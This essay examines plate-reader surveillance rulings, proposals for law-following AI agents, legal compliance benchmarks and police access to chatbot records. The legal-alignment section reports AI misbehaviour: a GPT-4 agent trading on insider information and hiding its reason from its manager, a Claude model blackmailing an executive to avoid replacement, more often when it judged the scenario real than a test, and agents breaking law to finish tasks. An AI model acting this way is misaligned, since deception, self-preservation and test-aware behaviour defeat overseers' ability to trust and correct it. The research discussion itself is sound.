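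This reasoning is more convincing about the gaps in the record than about the miles of road covered. Norfolk put its cameras at busy intersections, near freeway ramps and on the main routes in and out of the city, so they record a much larger share of trips than of road miles. A car that passes the same camera at 8 a.m. every weekday also reveals something about its driver's routine. Davis accepted that the data could sometimes help reconstruct a route or link a car to a particular church or business, but he did not think these occasional inferences revealed enough to make the system unconstitutional.

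He wrote five months before *Chatrie*, in which the Supreme Court held that obtaining just two hours of location data was a search and stressed how much a single trip can reveal. The decision makes it harder to defend a rule that protects people only when police can reconstruct nearly all of their movements. But Google's records included people's locations inside buildings, while Norfolk's cameras record only cars on the road.

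### Who can challenge a search

Davis also treated the recording of plates separately from police searches of the records. Schmidt and Arrington could challenge the recording, since the cameras kept photographing their cars, but not the searches, because Norfolk police had never looked up either car outside the lawsuit and there was no sign that they were about to.

This leaves many drivers without a practical way to challenge a search. Drivers have no standing to sue before police look up their plates, and they may never learn of the search afterwards. A criminal defendant is more likely to find out because prosecutors may want to use the results. Courts will therefore develop the law on these searches largely in cases against people accused of serious crimes, though the rulings also affect drivers whom police search and never charge.

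*Schmidt* and *Kyle* do not directly contradict each other, because Davis ruled on a city's continuing collection of data, while Hill ruled on one deputy's use of such data. But their reasoning does conflict, because Davis also considered what police could learn by searching Norfolk's database and still found no violation.

### How many sightings make a search

Judges often compare the amount of data in a new case with the amount in *Carpenter*. The following table makes that comparison for several cases. The daily figure for *Kyle* assumes 50 sightings over 30 days.

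| Case | Records | Average locations per day | Was it a search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Carpenter* (2018) | 127 days of cell tower records | 101 | Yes |
| Baltimore aerial case (2021) | 45 days of photographs from planes | Nearly continuous during flights | Yes |
| *United States v. Martin* (2024) | 30 days of Flock records | 0.1 | No |
| *Schmidt* (January 2026) | 21 days of Flock records | 2 to 3 | No |
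| *Chatrie* (June 2026) | Two hours of phone locations | About 720, at the rate Google logged them | Yes |
| *Kyle* (October 2026) | About a month of Flock records | 1.7 | Yes |

In *Martin*, a case from Richmond, Virginia, Flock had only three photographs of the defendant's car, according to Techdirt's *Federal Court Says Three Hits From Flock ALPR Cameras Isn’t Enough* (2024). Three photographs don't amount to a record of someone's life. But the number of sightings cannot explain why Kyle won and the Norfolk plaintiffs lost, since the cameras recorded her car fewer times a day than theirs.

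The location of the cameras may matter as much as their number. In a city, a driver can go almost anywhere in the 45 minutes between two sightings, but on a long highway trip, two sightings a hundred miles apart may leave only one likely route. About 50 records across several states could therefore outline Kyle's trip to California quite well, though not what she did there.

Davis considered only the records available in Norfolk, and a Virginia law limits the city to sharing its data with other police in the state. Alaniz searched a national network. A judge who counts only one city's cameras can greatly underestimate what an officer can find if thousands of other departments share their records with him.

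Any rule based on quantity is also hard for police to follow. Davis said that a city with a camera on every street corner might have a constitutional problem, but he did not say how many cameras would be too many. In *United States v. Sturdivant*, a robbery case that Davis cites, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Ohio called the issue "a close and difficult constitutional question". A department could start violating the Constitution because it bought a few more cameras or joined a larger network, even if its officers kept running the same searches.

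### Does a public road defeat privacy?

In November 2026, Bill Lewis, a federal judge in Alabama, considered and rejected Hill's ruling. The defendant, accused of taking a minor across state lines for sexual activity, had asked him to suppress evidence from a plate reader search. *Flock cameras score fourth Amendment win as courts split* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Lewis relied on the principle from *Knotts* that drivers have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their movements on public roads.

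Lewis wrote that Flock provides only "a snapshot of the suspect's location at a discrete time". It records a car only when the car passes a camera, and he thought it collected little information even then. Hill had warned that a growing network could become like "a fleet of drones hovering over an entire city". Lewis criticized her for speculating about the future and answered that judges must rule on the facts as they are.

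He took that answer almost word for word from *Martin*, the case with three photographs. The answer is a fair criticism of Hill's comparison with drones, but it is less persuasive against the rest of her ruling, because Flock had already recorded more than 50 sightings of Kyle's car when Alaniz searched for it.

The public-road argument probably can't settle the matter alone. *Knotts* left open whether more sophisticated surveillance should be treated differently, and five justices objected to the long tracking in *Jones* even though the car was on public roads. Davis accepted that police could go too far even if they tracked only a person's car. He disagreed with Hill mainly about whether plate readers had reached that point.

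### Two readings of the trend

The law professor Tokson (2026) argues in *Courts Are Striking Down Warrantless Flock Camera Use* that recent federal and state cases indicate that license plate readers are unconstitutional. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice expects more decisions like Hill's. He told Smalley that the factors the Supreme Court used in *Chatrie* fit plate readers "to a T".

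Flock Safety's *What the Supreme Court's Chatrie Decision Actually Means for ALPR Technology* presents the same decision as favorable to the company. Flock argues that the Court reaffirmed that people have less privacy on public roads than in private spaces, and that Flock's cameras make separate observations of vehicles instead of tracking a person's phone. Reason, which is sympathetic to critics of the cameras, also considers legal challenges unlikely to succeed. The day after Hill ruled, a California judge dismissed a lawsuit arguing that San Jose's plate readers violated the state constitution.

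Reason better describes the rulings so far, but many of them came before *Chatrie*, and some of the judges warned that their answer could change as the networks grew. In August 2026, a federal judge in Mississippi applied *Chatrie* to another kind of location data, citing it in ruling that tower dumps are unconstitutional general warrants. Tokson may therefore be right about where the law is heading, although the Alabama ruling, issued two weeks after his article, shows that judges can consider *Chatrie* and still side with the police.

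Appeals courts will have to resolve the disagreement. The plaintiffs in *Schmidt* have appealed to the Fourth Circuit, which decided the Baltimore case, and their appeal was still pending in October 2026. Flock said it expected an appeal in *Kyle* too and predicted that Hill's ruling would be overturned. As of October 7, prosecutors had not said whether they would appeal, and no appeal appears to have been reported by early December.

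## AI agents designed to obey the law

The deputy in Tulsa County could stop Melisa Kyle because she had broken a minor traffic rule. Driverless cars give police fewer grounds for such stops, though the cars still break some rules. Other AI agents spend money, sign contracts and file forms, and inspectors and prosecutors choose which violations in that work to pursue, much as police do on the road. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build agents that refuse to break the law even when the people they work for order them to. If agents did this reliably, officials would have fewer violations to choose from. But somebody would first have to decide what counts as a violation, and that decision would apply to every copy of the agent.

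### The duty to refuse

O'Keefe and colleagues contrast law-following AI with what they call AI henchmen. A henchman is loyal to its owner and will commit a crime when that helps, unless the owner would probably get caught. They compare it to the "bad man" whom the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. described in 1897, who cares about the law only because of its penalties. Many drivers treat the speed limit this way, going as fast as they think the police will tolerate. A law-following agent would obey the laws that applied to it even if nobody could catch it breaking them.

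The duty to refuse comes from agency law, which governs people who act for others, such as employees and brokers. A human agent must generally obey the person he works for, but only if the instructions are lawful. If he carries out an unlawful order, he is personally liable, and a court won't enforce a contract that required him to carry it out. These rules assume that the agent has his own duty to obey the law and something to lose by breaking it. An AI agent has no such duty today, so its owner could benefit from illegal acts that a human employee might have refused to commit.

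O'Keefe and colleagues would have the law impose duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them any rights. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) cites Spanish investment funds as a precedent. These funds are not legal persons, but they have their own tax numbers and assets, and people can sue them. An AI agent could similarly have money set aside to pay its fines. Hernandez Delgado considers this legal part of the proposal feasible but doubts the technical part, which is getting the software to obey.

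O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal puts the core of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) ahead of narrower rules, and it does not cover every law. For example, they consider it more important that an agent never help with a murder than that it never jaywalk. They are also open to agents taking some legal risks, because the law is often unclear and some disobedience helps it develop. More than forty scholars discussed these questions at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) was not intended to set out a consensus.

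This choice matters a great deal for police discretion because a short list of important laws would leave out the minor rules that give officers a reason to stop almost anyone. For example, an agent could satisfy the core version of the proposal and still drive 41 mph in a 35 mph zone.

O'Keefe and colleagues expect reliable law-following to reduce both policing and surveillance. If the government could trust privately owned agents to obey the law, it would have less reason to investigate them and would intrude less on their owners. This seems right, but officials would need some basis for that trust. Testing an agent once may not be enough, and monitoring it continuously would produce more records of what its owner does. Some people would also keep using henchmen, or no agent at all, and inspectors could focus on them, as police might focus on the remaining human drivers.

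### Unlawful orders from the government

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the case for law-following AI is strongest when agents work for a government. Human officials can refuse unlawful orders. Soldiers have a duty to disobey some of them, and civil servants have a right to refuse, although its extent is unclear. Officials who obey such orders risk prosecution or a lawsuit. An elected leader who wants to become a dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and civil servants, and may fail if enough of them refuse. Replacing them with AI agents loyal to the leader would remove that obstacle.

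The same problem can arise without a coup. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prisoner who must take medicine every day for a month or suffer permanent damage to his eyesight. He insults a guard, and the warden retaliates by forging a doctor's note that tells the prison pharmacy to stop the medicine. The prisoner's sight is damaged. Today he could sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state would probably pay the damages.

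If an AI agent runs the prison in the official's place and forges the same note, the prisoner may have no legal remedy, even though his injury is the same. He can't sue the agent, because the statute applies only to a "person". The medical staff are not liable, because they believed the forged note. In the example, the state is also immune from suit.

They propose testing an agent before it takes on such a role and disqualifying it if it does not reliably follow the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) made this case for a wider audience in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*. The longer article also considers keeping AI agents out of government. It takes no firm position but gives several reasons to doubt the idea: citizens would miss out on faster services, rival countries might use them anyway, and officials may need trustworthy AI to oversee other AI.

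A law-following agent could have prevented some police abuse of license plate readers. If it had checked each request against an open case, it could have refused the Georgia police chief's first search for his ex-girlfriend, whereas the audit log helped investigators only afterwards.

The proposal would do much less about pretextual stops, since *Whren* allows them. If an officer told an agent to watch a particular car on camera until the driver broke a traffic law, the order would probably be lawful, and a law-following agent could keep watching for longer than any officer would. The proposal protects people from officials who break the law, but officials who use broad laws selectively could give the agent the same orders as before.

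An agent also has difficulty obeying the law when the law is unsettled. For example, federal judges in Oklahoma disagree on whether police need a warrant to search a month of plate reader records. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that an agent could predict how a court would probably rule. If a deputy in Tulsa requested this search without a warrant, an agent using that approach would probably have run it before Judge Hill's decision in *Kyle* and had more reason to hesitate afterwards.

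When predicting whether an act is legal, the agent must ignore the chance that its owner could hide evidence, bribe a judge or get a pardon, since none of these would make the act legal. Prediction also works poorly for rules that bind the government but rarely come before a court.

The president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, usually through the Justice Department. If AI agents had to accept these interpretations, an administration could give an order and also declare it lawful. But letting agents reject them might allow a legal interpretation built into software to override the president's. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether agents should have to accept them. Human officials face the same conflict, but each decides individually, so some usually obey a doubtful order and others resist. Thousands of copies of one agent would probably all make the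 same decision.

### Where human law fits AI badly

In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) survey the wider field of legal alignment, which means designing AI systems to comply with legal rules, interpret their instructions as lawyers interpret statutes, and adopt legal structures such as a trustee's duty of loyalty. They see legal compliance as a minimum, because much harmful behavior is legal. They also describe several ways in which laws written for humans suit AI poorly.

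Intent is one difficulty in designing AI agents to obey the law. Fraud usually requires that a person knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was, and it is unclear what it would mean for software to know this. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that this may not matter for many purposes. An agent complies with a law against deceptive business practices if it never makes a false or misleading statement to get someone's property, whatever its state of mind. Legislators could also write a separate criminal code for agents that leaves out intent or replaces it with an objective test.

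If the law ignored intent for AI agents, violations would be easier to prove, but there could also be more of them. A shopkeeper who accidentally gives the wrong weight for a product has not committed fraud. Under such a law, the same mistake by her agent would be a violation, and an inspector would have one more violation to choose from when deciding what to pursue.

Scale is a second problem. Kolt and colleagues warn that something harmless when a person does it can be harmful when AI systems do it at great speed or in great numbers. A patient who books appointments at three clinics and later cancels two causes a minor nuisance. If a million agents did the same for their users, clinics would have trouble planning their days. No agent would have broken a rule, so inspectors would have nothing to punish until legislators wrote a new one.

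Like Hartzog and colleagues, Kolt and colleagues worry about applying laws strictly when legislators expected only partial enforcement. Their example is a car that obeys every traffic law and so won't exceed the speed limit in a medical emergency.

An agent might also obey the wording of a law while defeating its purpose. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's financial data and laws and telling it to make the maximum profit legally. He expects it to find loopholes, some too complicated for people to notice. Hernandez Delgado argues that the obvious remedy, having agents follow the purpose of the law, brings back the arguments about values that following the law was supposed to avoid. This is partly right, but judges who look for a statute's purpose work from its text, its history and earlier cases, which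 leave them less room than a general instruction to do good.

Some laws are unjust. Kolt and colleagues write that a well-designed system would not comply with laws supporting genocide or slavery. They are less sure about ordinary unfairness, such as a tax that falls mainly on a minority with little political power. An agent that decides which laws to obey has discretion much like a prosecutor's, without having been appointed to use it.

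### How reliably agents comply

Researchers have begun to test whether agents obey the law while doing ordinary work. *EU-Agent-Bench* (2025) measures how often agents break EU law without being asked to, by giving them harmless-looking requests and checking whether their actions would be illegal. It covers 600 hand-curated categories in six areas of law. Supplying the text of the relevant regulation improved compliance but did not guarantee it, so ignorance of the law can't fully explain the violations. The test checks individual actions, and agents might do better or worse on long tasks in which one step depends on another.

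Other tests create conflicts between an agent's task and the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that agents tend to prioritize completing the task over complying with US copyright law. For example, an agent building a website may find a suitable photograph that it has no right to use. *Beyond Goodhart's Law* (2026) introduces MAC-Bench, a benchmark that turns regulations such as the EU's data protection law into situations where an agent can't easily both succeed and comply. It checks every step because an agent can break rules along the way and still deliver a result that looks proper.

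Kolt and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 managed a simulated stock portfolio and received a tip about a coming merger. It traded on the tip even though it had been told that management disapproved of insider trading, then hid the real reason for the trade from its manager. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the experiment shows why asking an agent afterwards what it did isn't enough.

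A more basic objection is that agents may behave differently during tests. Hernandez Delgado calls this "performative compliance" and bases the concern partly on experiments at Anthropic. In one, AI models with access to a fictional company's email learned that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

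The scenario was artificial, and what a model writes about its situation may not be what drives its behavior. We also can't infer much about newer models from the percentages. But the gap is a serious problem for the plan to certify government agents before they start work, because an agent that recognizes the test could pass it and act differently later.

Hernandez Delgado recommends testing whether agents behave differently in different settings, and monitoring and restricting them once they are in use. Monitoring would catch some of what the tests miss, but it would also weaken the hope that law-following agents would need less surveillance.

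Even a very reliable agent would sometimes break the law. Suppose an agent runs a small business and takes 200 legally regulated actions a week. If it gets 99.9% of them right, it will still commit about ten violations a year. An inspector determined to penalize the business could probably find one, but would have to work harder than a police officer following a car.

### What "reasonable" leaves open

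How far an agent's compliance reduces official discretion depends on how the law is written. Lawyers distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a 35 mph speed limit or a March 15 filing deadline, specifies in advance what the law requires. A standard uses a term such as "reasonable" or "safe", which someone must later apply to the facts. An agent can be confident that it has complied with a clear rule, but under a standard it can only make a good guess about what an official or a judge will accept.

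The two aren't perfectly distinct. The programmers in Shay and Hartzog's experiment had to decide how to count offenses even for a speed limit, but a car that never exceeded the limit would clearly have committed none.

Traffic codes contain standards as well as rules. Many states forbid following another car more closely than is "reasonable and prudent". An officer can decide that a driverless car followed a truck too closely even if the car never exceeded the speed limit. The car's sensors would show a judge the exact distance, but the judge would still have to decide whether it was reasonable and prudent.

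Tax law has an example of a standard that an agent might have to apply. Suppose Dana owns and runs a garden design company that makes $150,000 a year before paying her. It is taxed as an S corporation, a common form for small American businesses. She must take a reasonable salary for her work, and she and the company together owe 15.3% of it in payroll taxes. She can take the rest of the company's earnings as profit, free of payroll tax, so she would like a low salary. But the law gives no formula for the lowest one allowed.

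Dana uses an AI agent to run the payroll and prepare the tax returns. She tells it to set her salary at $20,000. The agent finds that people who do similar work nearby earn between $70,000 and $100,000, so it refuses. This is an easy case. In a real case that ended in 2012, an accountant in Iowa had paid himself $24,000 a year, and the courts decided that a reasonable salary was $91,044.

The agent still has to choose a figure. The table shows three instructions its developer might have given it to make it obey the law. The salaries are illustrative, and the last column excludes effects on income tax.

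| Developer's instruction | Dana's salary | Payroll taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the lowest figure with good support | $70,000 | $10,710 |
| Choose the figure a court would most likely set | $85,000 | $13,005 |
| Avoid any figure an inspector might question | $100,000 | $15,300 |

Dana pays $4,590 more under the last instruction than under the first. If 100,000 business owners in her position used the same agent, together they would pay $459 million more a year. Neither Congress nor the tax authority would have decided which amount they paid. Human accountants make the same judgment today, but each makes it separately, and a client who thinks one is too cautious can find another.

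An inspector who audits Dana will find that the arithmetic is right and the forms arrived on time, so he can no longer use a late filing as an excuse to look further. He can still question the salary, because a reasonable person could defend $70,000 or $100,000. He can also look for facts the agent didn't have when it applied the law, such as a customer's cash payment to Dana.

So inspectors would no longer find most of the small mistakes that now let them penalize almost anyone, but they could still dispute judgment calls. Those disputes might matter more. If the tax authority challenged Dana's $70,000 salary and won, the developer would probably change the figure for all 100,000 owners. An official choosing whom to audit would in effect be choosing which case sets the policy for everyone else.

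The authority could avoid this by turning the standard into a rule, for example by accepting any salary of at least half the company's profit. Agents would all comply, and inspectors could dispute only the facts. But the rule would be too strict for some businesses and too lenient for others, and agents would have an incentive to look for ways to make the profit look smaller.

### Who selects the cases

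The developer of a law-following agent exercises discretion similar to a police officer's when choosing whom to stop, but does so before anyone has broken a rule. The decisions Kolt and colleagues list include which areas of law the agent should obey, how it should interpret them, how certain its compliance must be, and which country's law applies when the user, the server and the people affected are in different places. AI companies currently make most of these choices in documents they write themselves, with little public input.

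Developers can also make agents treat users differently. A developer could have an agent check the law strictly for individual customers but let large companies write their own instructions. The agent would then refuse an individual's request but carry out the same request for a company. No official would have made that distinction, and a person refused by software generally has no court to appeal to.

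Kolt expects a small number of AI models to underlie most agents, which would spread each model's errors and values widely. If the tax authority's agent runs on the same model as Dana's, for example, both may misread a rule in the same way, and the inspection will miss the error. If the authority's agent runs on a different model that reads the rule more strictly, it may flag all 100,000 returns.

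Kolt suggests that agents could eventually decide which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Today thousands of officers and inspectors make those choices, each with their own biases. If agents made them, whoever writes the agents' instructions could redirect the whole enforcement effort by changing a sentence. A law-following agent should refuse to audit the governor's critics, but it would have no obvious reason to refuse an instruction to audit restaurants first, even if the governor had chosen restaurants because of who owns them.

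Judges could have similar power. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a single district judge might change how every law-following agent interprets a law. A mistaken ruling today affects the parties first and spreads slowly, because officials and companies elsewhere can wait for other courts. Agents could adopt it everywhere within hours, though such a quick, uniform change would be an advantage when the ruling was right. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes to a panel of district judges chosen at random from around the country, which would make it harder for one judge's unusual views to prevail.

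Some ways of enforcing the proposal would concentrate power further. O'Keefe and colleagues mention AI chips that would run only agents certified as law-following. These chips could keep lawbreaking agents out of data centers, but the certifying body could also block any agent whose interpretation of the law it disliked.

Publishing the instructions would be a milder safeguard. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose which laws their agents must follow and how well the agents follow them. Kolt and colleagues want outsiders to be able to examine the actual instructions in use, with trade secrets removed if necessary. But people who know how much an agent allows can stay just inside the limit, as drivers do when they know a speed camera's threshold.

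Without it, changes could be very hard to notice. When Chicago lowered its speed camera threshold, the change was public and drivers got tickets in the mail. If a developer told its agent to choose the safest salary instead of the lowest well-supported one, Dana would pay $4,590 more in payroll taxes and might assume the law had changed.

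## Police access to the records AI assistants keep

When Dana told her agent to set her salary at $20,000, it refused, so she broke no law. But the agent's log may still contain her request. An inspector who obtained the log would learn that she had tried to pay herself far less than the going rate, which her tax return would not show.

### What the companies keep and hand over

A chatbot's provider can store the user's prompts, the responses, and any files the user uploads or the chatbot creates. It also has account details, such as a name, email address and payment information. An agent may need to record more. To book a clinic appointment, for example, it might log the clinics it compared, the time it chose, the payment and, if the user allows it, the phone's location. Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, points out that a model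 is more useful when it remembers more, but that this memory also gives the company a fuller log of the user's life.

Police and courts, as well as the provider, can affect how long these records last. Under its policy, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, can be asked by police to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for another 90, while they seek a legal order (OpenAI, 2026). Without such a request, the records may be deleted before police obtain the order.

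OpenAI requires a warrant before it gives police the content of conversations, but only a subpoena for account details. It normally notifies the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids it. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, also notifies users and encourages agencies to ask its customers for the data directly. The developer xAI has a looser policy, which Pfefferkorn quotes as requiring "appropriate legal process such as a subpoena, court order, or warrant".

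Government requests to OpenAI have risen quickly, according to its report for late 2024, its report for late 2025 and OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page:

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

The total grew about elevenfold in 18 months, from 71 to 794, but is still far smaller than the number Google receives. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed data for 62 of the 75 content requests but only one of the ten emergency requests. Anthropic received only two content requests in the same period and provided data for both. It also provided data for seven of the 20 requests it received for account details.

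Police get far more information about ChatGPT users from OpenAI's own reports than by requesting it. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material or child endangerment to a national clearinghouse, which reviews them and sends them to police. That is about 160 reports for every government request, though several reports can concern the same person.

### Warrants and chats as evidence

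In October 2025, *DHS Ordered OpenAI To Share User Data* (Brewster, 2025) reported the first known federal warrant for ChatGPT data, which came from an investigation of child abuse sites on the dark web. Homeland Security agents had struggled for a year to identify the person running the sites. The suspect then told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some prompts and the responses to them.

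Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, explains that investigators used two distinctive prompts and the responses to them to find a ChatGPT account. The warrant described these texts and asked OpenAI for the user's name, address, payment data and other conversations. OpenAI supplied a spreadsheet. The government later arrested a suspect. The FBI has since used a warrant to get a known suspect's prompts to Grok, xAI's chatbot.

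Former federal prosecutor Damien Diggs expects many more such warrants, according to Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025). Chats already appear in criminal and civil cases. Slashdot's *Chatbot Conversations Can Become Evidence in Court* (2026) summarizes a Washington Post investigation, which found that a growing number of Americans had had their private chatbot conversations become public in court. Police don't always need the provider's help, since a suspect's unlocked phone may display the whole chat history, but they generally need a warrant to search the phone too.

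A warrant requirement protects less than a privilege does. With a warrant, police can read someone's diary, but attorney–client privilege normally keeps confidential conversations with a lawyer out of court. People also ask chatbots about their legal worries, and TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* (2026) warns them not to assume these chats are private. A chatbot isn't a lawyer, so someone who asks it whether he has committed a crime probably can't claim the privilege. He would have a better argument if his lawyer had told him to use the chatbot to prepare notes for their meeting.

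### When should a company call the police?

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described gun violence in her chats. About a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police, according to *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a critical account by the law firm Edelson. The company banned her but did not report her. On February 10, 2026, she killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself.

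OpenAI's head of global policy explained the decision not to call the police in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers had not found "credible and imminent planning", the company's threshold for calling them. OpenAI also did not discover Van Rootselaar's second account until after her name became public.

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had made its criteria more flexible in the months before the letter. The criteria no longer required a user to mention a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, the company would have reported the account it banned in June. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

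OpenAI's public wording has also become firmer. In 2025 the company wrote that it "may refer" imminent threats to the police, and Al-Sibai reported that this statement had angered many users. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, the company wrote that it notifies police when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. Software scans what users write, and trained staff review the conversations it flags.

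Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologized for not alerting the police, and British Columbia's premier called the apology "grossly insufficient", DW reported. Survivors and the province have sued the company. In a separate lawsuit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

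Even if OpenAI had called the police in June, they might not have been able to do much about an attack that came eight months later. A lower threshold for reporting users also means more mistakes. Suppose 800 million people use a chatbot and 100 of them are planning an attack. If the company reports 90 of the 100 but misjudges one in every 100,000 other users, it will also report about 8,000 people who aren't planning anything, some of whom may be writing crime novels. OpenAI has said that frequent referrals could distress young people if officers turned up unannounced.

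Reporting someone as dangerous is much more serious than banning an account, and the company makes this decision before any judge is involved. The Fourth Amendment generally doesn't restrict a company that acts on its own initiative, as Waymo did in its call about the teenagers in San Mateo. If courts decide that providers have a duty to warn, providers will have a strong incentive to report doubtful cases. A victim's family could sue over a missed threat, while someone who got an unnecessary police visit might find it hard to sue.

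### Does *Chatrie* protect a chat log?

Because OpenAI demands a warrant for content, courts have rarely had to decide whether the Constitution requires one. No court appears to have ruled directly on this since *Chatrie*. The answer matters because a company can change its policy, and some may accept less than a warrant.

The Stored Communications Act may require a warrant in any case. Pfefferkorn argues that prompts and responses are plainly the contents of electronic communications, because courts have long treated data that people send to websites that way. Homeland Security cited the act when it applied for the ChatGPT warrant, although she concedes that the agent may have copied the language from a template.

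A recent ruling casts some doubt on whether the act covers ChatGPT. On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep most of the Tumbler Ridge chats sealed. OpenAI had cited the act as one reason for secrecy, but she found that the company had not shown the act applies to ChatGPT, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The decision concerned court files in a civil case, and another judge who hears better arguments could decide differently. If the act doesn't apply, users will depend much more on *Chatrie*.

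The Supreme Court based its decision in *Chatrie* partly on how revealing location data is, and chat logs seem at least as revealing. Location data may show that someone spent an hour at a clinic, while her chats may include her symptoms and fears. The government could cite Justice Alito's dissent, where he wrote that Google searches and Venmo payments "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine", according to Stevens & Lee's *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*. But Alito also thought the majority had drawn an arbitrary line, and a later court could remove it by protecting searches and chats too.

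The U.S. Supreme Court majority also considered whether users regard the records as their own. It compared Location History to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which people consider private even when a company stores them. The law firm Paul Weiss takes this as a sign that the warrant requirement may extend to such files. Saved chats are similar, since people return to them and often upload the kinds of documents the Court mentioned. An agent's technical log is less similar if the user never sees it, but that may not be decisive, because *Carpenter* protected cell tower records that most phone users don't know exist.

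The government's best argument is that users share their chats voluntarily. A phone's location is a by-product of using the phone, but people type a prompt so that the company's computers will process it. Judge Sidney Stein similarly wrote in a copyright case against OpenAI that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their conversations to the company, which made their privacy interests weaker than those of people whose calls were secretly recorded (Pearl Cohen's *OpenAI Must Produce Millions of User Conversation Logs in Discovery*). But he ruled before *Chatrie*, and the plaintiffs were to receive 20 million chats with identifying details removed, whereas police usually want to know who wrote a message.

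MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that in August 2026 OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a privacy lawsuit because the user had accepted terms under which OpenAI may disclose prompts to third parties. Prosecutors could quote that argument, but it probably wouldn't be enough to defeat a Fourth Amendment claim. Google had given its users a similar warning, and the majority in *Chatrie* still held that they had not truly shared their data. In the Court's view, sharing means wanting the other party to see or use the information. A person who asks a chatbot about a rash wants an answer and doesn't particularly want OpenAI's employees to know about it.

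Agents make privacy harder to claim because they pass information on. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel at which lawyers warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy when several agents or plug-ins have access to the data. An agent booking a clinic visit might send the patient's symptoms to a scheduling service and her card number to a payment company. The clinic needs the symptoms to treat her, so the agent has shared them in the ordinary sense of the word.

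The law professor Solove (2026), in *When Can the Government Get Your Data?*, thinks *Chatrie* dramatically curtails the third-party doctrine. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026) is more cautious and notes that the Court did not settle when information is "truly shared". Courts seem likely to protect the text of a private chat, because it resembles an email and is at least as revealing as a map of someone's movements. Protection for account details and purchases is less certain. Even if courts protected an agent's own list of purchases, police could still ask the bank for its records, which remain under the third-party doctrine.

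### Everyone who asked the same question

Investigators in the dark web case already had a text and sought the ChatGPT warrant to find out who had written it. They had lengthy responses to quote, so the warrant was unlikely to identify the wrong person. A keyword warrant to a search engine can reach many more people. Pfefferkorn gives the example of a street address where someone has set a fire. The arsonist may have searched for the address, but so may party guests, a taxi driver and someone delivering pizza.

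State courts disagree about these searches. According to Paul Weiss, a Colorado court decided in 2023 that the Fourth Amendment required a warrant for such a search, while a Pennsylvania court decided in 2025 that it did not. Both decisions came before *Chatrie*, which left open whether a warrant that names no suspect can be valid.

Pfefferkorn uses the term "reverse prompt warrant" for a demand to identify everyone who typed a given question into a chatbot. OpenAI's policy requires police to identify the account unambiguously, which should rule out such requests. But if OpenAI can find one account from a prompt, it can presumably find many the same way.

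AI would also let police search records by meaning. A keyword search for an address misses users who referred to the place in other words. OpenAI already uses AI models to look for signs of violence in conversations, so a provider could probably also use a model to find every user who seemed to be hiding income or planning to attend a banned protest. Police could also search AI agents' records for actions, such as buying both fertilizer and a prepaid phone, or booking a room near a clinic in another state. Any of these searches could identify people who had broken no law.

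Such a search would be particularly useful to an official who had already picked a person to investigate and wanted a reason. People often mention minor offenses to chatbots, such as paying a babysitter in cash without reporting it, and an official with access to the chat logs could search years of conversations for something to pursue. A warrant limited to one crime and a short period would prevent much of this.

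### Keeping less

Pfefferkorn's rule for companies that store readable data about their users is "if you keep it, they will come". Deleting chats sooner would leave police less to request. But it would make an assistant less useful to people who want it to remember them, and might make it harder to spot a pattern of threats that develops over months.

A court can also order a company to keep records it promised to delete. Belanger (2025) reported in *NYT to start searching deleted ChatGPT logs after beating OpenAI in court* that OpenAI had to keep all ChatGPT logs indefinitely in the copyright case, including chats that users had deleted or marked as temporary. OpenAI objected that this broke with its privacy norms, but Stein replied that its user agreement allowed it to keep data for legal reasons. The company preserved tens of billions of logs, according to Jones Walker. Such orders can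 end, but while one is in force, the company still keeps the chats that users delete.

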